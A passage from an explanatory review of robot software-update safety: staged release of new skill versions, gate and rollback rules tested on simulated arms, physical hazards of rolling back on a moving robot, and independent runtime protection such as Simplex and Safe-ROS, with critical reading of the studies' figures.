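The checks on behaviour and recovery are meant to catch changes that break no single rule. Qin and colleagues give the example of an updated grasping skill that succeeds more often but grips 40 per cent harder and skips an alignment check. Each movement stays within the force limit, but anomalies rise from 5 to 18 per cent, and the rollback procedure relied on the skipped check.

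The whole process has seven stages:

1. Registration: the system stores the new version with its origin and declared changes, but does not let it run.
2. Compatibility validation: the system applies the four checks.
3. Sandbox evaluation: the new version performs ordinary tasks, then tasks with noise, delays or missing tools.
4. Shadow deployment: it runs beside the active version on the same inputs.
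5. Gated activation: it takes control, under conditions that depend on the setting. The system may accept a version in simulation, restrict it on a real robot and reject it where people work.
6. Online monitoring: the system looks for declining performance, rule violations and anomalies.
7. Rollback and audit: if necessary, the system restores the previous version, and it keeps a record of everything that happened.

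Unlike the admission checks for AI-written updates, this process continues after the robot has adopted the new version.

#### The experiment

Qin and colleagues tested the process on a simulated robot arm that grasped, aligned and placed objects. For each of these three skills, they created six harmless new versions and eight faulty ones, 42 in total. They describe the faulty versions as changing the module's interface, requiring wider permissions, behaving worse or making recovery harder.

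They compared the process with two baselines. One never updated the robot, and the other installed every new version immediately. These are the averages of 15 repetitions in the last of six update rounds:

| | No updates | Immediate installation | Staged process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60.0% | 0% |
| Runs with policy violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

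An unsafe activation is a new version that takes control and then causes unsafe behaviour. The difference between 60 per cent and zero is statistically significant (p = 0.003), but its size depends on how many faulty versions the researchers supplied. Of the 42 versions, 24 (57 per cent) were faulty, and a system that installs everything will install faulty versions at roughly that rate. The spread of the results suggests that the final version was unsafe in nine repetitions and safe in the other six. A second comparison, with only five repetitions, gave 40 per cent.

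Immediate installation raised task success by 7.4 percentage points compared with no updates, and the staged process raised it by 1.9. By these averages, the staged process kept about a quarter of the gain, although Qin and colleagues write that it preserves most of the benefit. The difference between immediate and staged updating could also be due to chance (p = 0.094).

#### What each stage caught

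The initial screening blocked 18 of the 24 faulty versions and accepted all 18 harmless ones. The six it missed were deliberately close to the threshold, and Qin and colleagues report that later stages caught them. Screening caught only 37.5 per cent of the faulty versions when the researchers relaxed the thresholds by 10 per cent, and all of them when they tightened the thresholds by the same amount.

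In the scores published for one repetition, the recovery check rejected no versions. The strongest recovery fault lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.97, still above the 0.80 threshold. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the check would stop a version from which the robot could not recover.

Shadow running detected 40 per cent of the regressions found before activation. In each repetition, it found an average of 17 cases of policy drift that the sandbox had missed, and all 8 cases of retry instability, in which the robot repeats failed attempts erratically. This supports having both stages, since each can reveal faults that the other misses.

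The 40 per cent depends on the mix of faults. The figures imply about 80 detections per repetition, so without the retry faults, the share would have been about a third. The "live" inputs were also simulated. Shadow running in a real warehouse could reveal more faults, because the workers and lighting differ from the simulator's, or fewer, if most of the faults appear only when the new version is in control.

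Rollback succeeded in 79.6 per cent of attempts after the researchers disturbed the sensors, delayed the motors or changed the objects. A failure rate of about one in five is high for a last resort. If ten warehouse robots needed a rollback and each had an independent 80 per cent chance of success, all ten would succeed only about 11 per cent of the time.

#### Problems with the evidence

To find out what each stage contributes, Qin and colleagues compared the full process with six reduced versions. Without shadow running, unsafe activations rose from zero to 6.2 per cent, and without monitoring to 10.4 per cent. But they calculated these figures from the logs of the full process instead of running the reduced versions, which can miss interactions between stages. They report that they reran two of the six and found differences of less than 2 percentage points, but elsewhere they list rerunning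 the same two as future work.

The paper also uses its false-accept rate inconsistently. It defines the rate as the share of faulty versions that become active. But in a test of three increasingly strict settings, the rate was between 54 and 64 per cent, although the system had supposedly caught every faulty version. Qin and colleagues attribute the increase to stricter rules rejecting more versions, including harmless ones. If the figure actually counts rejected harmless versions, more than half of the useful updates never reached the robot.

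Some of the runs may not have simulated physics in detail. According to the paper, screening one version takes 2 to 5 seconds in the physics simulator, but a complete run of the three-way comparison took 89 milliseconds, so the timed runs must have used something much simpler.

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they used no real robot and built the faults to match the checks. They also did not test a release across several robots, so the study provides no evidence about how many robots should receive a new version first.

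### What a release gate and a rollback cost

A companion study measured two of these mechanisms on neural networks that were actually retrained. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, trained a simulated two-armed robot to insert a peg into a hole. In each of four training runs, they damaged the new version three times by adding random noise to its weights, which made 12 regressions in total. They then compared three release rules:

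- With no gate, every new version went into use.
- With a gate, the old and new versions each performed 30 fresh trials, and the new one went into use only if its average reward was no more than 10 per cent lower.
- With rollback, every new version went into use, but the system restored the previous one if the reward fell more than 15 per cent below the median of the last three rounds.

The gate stopped all 12 regressions. Qin and colleagues point out that they chose the noise to make this almost certain, since each damaged version lost at least 16 per cent of its reward. A more informative result is that the gate also rejected 22.5 per cent of the versions they had not damaged. The rate ranged from zero in two training runs to 50 per cent in another. Nobody knows how many of the rejected undamaged versions were improvements, because retraining can also make a network worse.

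The rollback rule caught nine of the 12 regressions and raised no false alarms. The three it missed were all in the same training run, where the reward fell by 6.0 to 13.4 per cent, within the permitted 15 per cent. Performance took about one more round of training to recover with or without the rule, but without it, performance never recovered from one of the 12 regressions during the period measured.

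Small losses can add up under such a rule, as they can under a change plan approved in advance. If every new version performs 5 per cent worse than the last, each is only 9.75 per cent below the median of the previous three, so the rule never triggers, even though the robot has lost 40 per cent of its performance after ten updates.

Average reward is also a poor measure of safety. If a warehouse robot began failing to detect one worker in 1,000, its average reward would hardly change. Neither rule would reveal the problem unless the engineers also set separate limits for missed workers and late stops.

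### Why a rollback can fail on a moving robot

An old program restored on a robot may start in a situation it has never handled, whereas restoring one on a web server usually returns the server to a known state.

Suppose the arm is holding a box above its base when the system switches back to the old version. If that version starts by opening the gripper, as it did every morning when the gripper was empty, the box falls. Even without a load, the arm may be wedged between two shelves and need a careful path out. Qin and colleagues used a physics simulator for their staged process, where the program can instantly reset the arm to an earlier position. They acknowledge that this makes recovery much easier than on a real robot.

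Stored data can be another obstacle to rollback. Suppose the old version saves the stop distance in millimetres and the new one saves it in metres. After a rollback, the old version reads "1.2" as 1.2 millimetres and does not stop for people. Restoring yesterday's settings file would fix this, but restoring all of yesterday's data would also bring back a record that a shelf is empty when the robot has since put a box there.

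A partial rollback can create a combination that nobody has tested. For example, a later release might lengthen the stop distance from 1.2 metres to 1.5 and introduce gentler braking that takes 1.425 metres to stop the robot. If the rollback restores the 1.2-metre stop distance but leaves the new brake settings in place, the robot will hit a standing worker.

There may also be no safe moment to switch back. If loading the old detector takes two seconds, a robot at full speed travels 3 metres without detecting anyone. LITHE, a system by Lim and Clites that Qin and colleagues cite, can replace a control program without interrupting a loop that runs 1,000 times a second. That removes the gap, but the old program still has to handle the robot's current speed, load and position.

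Stopping before switching software versions is usually safer, but the robot should not stop in front of an emergency exit or with a box above someone's head. The warehouse robot could drive slowly to a free area, put down its box and park first. If the fault is in the stop function, even that short trip may be too dangerous, and a supervisor should stop the robot through the independent emergency circuit.

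Even a perfect rollback restores only the software. Qin and colleagues note in the study of skill modules that an old network's performance depends on surroundings that may have changed since its training. If the warehouse has since installed dimmer lights, the old detector may do worse than before. The engineers should therefore test the rollback in the sandbox too, with a loaded gripper and current data and lighting, and repeat a few stops with a dummy before the robot returns to work.

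### Protection that does not depend on the new version

Rollback takes effect only after a person or an automated check has detected a problem. The Simplex pattern offers faster protection by pairing a complex controller with a simple, well-verified one. A monitor switches to the simple controller when the robot approaches a dangerous state.

In the warehouse, the simple controller might do nothing except brake. It would have to take over while braking can still prevent a collision. At full speed with the original brakes, that means at least 1.05 metres from a standing worker, and farther away if the worker may be walking. The engineers would then have to verify the monitor and the braking controller, but not every decision of the new planner. The protection would still depend on measuring the distance correctly.

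*Safe-ROS* applies a related idea to a wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites, with a safety program that can only stop the robot. The proofs described earlier cover the stopping logic, but not sensor processing, ROS messaging or the safety of the whole robot. Only the tests in a simulated nuclear store and in the laboratory show that the robot detects an obstacle and stops.

The rule itself, a stop at 5 centimetres, would not be enough for a faster robot. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and its original brakes, the warehouse robot could stop within that distance only at speeds up to 0.19 metres per second.

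The safety program and the navigation software share a computer, a laser scanner and the program that reduces the scanner's three-dimensional measurements to a flat scan. If the flat scan leaves out an overhanging pipe, neither can detect it, and if the conversion program crashes, both stop receiving scans.

A shared sensor can remove most of the benefit of a second system. Suppose navigation and the safety program each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both miss one obstacle in a million. But if a tenth of each system's failures come from the shared scan, both miss about one in 10,000, which is 100 times as many. A separate sensor of a different type would help more than a second program that reads the same data.

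Tests of runtime protection also need to check whether the robot can still do its job. In the study of skill modules, Qin and colleagues built a safety layer that removed at least 98 per cent of rule violations in five single-arm tasks. It did so by replacing almost every movement command with zero, and the robot completed none of the tasks. The researchers had placed a forbidden zone in the middle of the area where the arm had to work. In the original test program, the layer also never received the arm's real position and used the centre of that zone instead.

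On a sixth task, with two arms, the layer removed only 34.9 per cent of violations, because it monitored just one of the arms. Qin and colleagues recommend first checking that a safety layer allows a movement known to be safe. In the warehouse, the engineers could send the robot on a normal delivery through an empty aisle with the safety layer switched on, and compare the position the layer receives with the robot's measured position.
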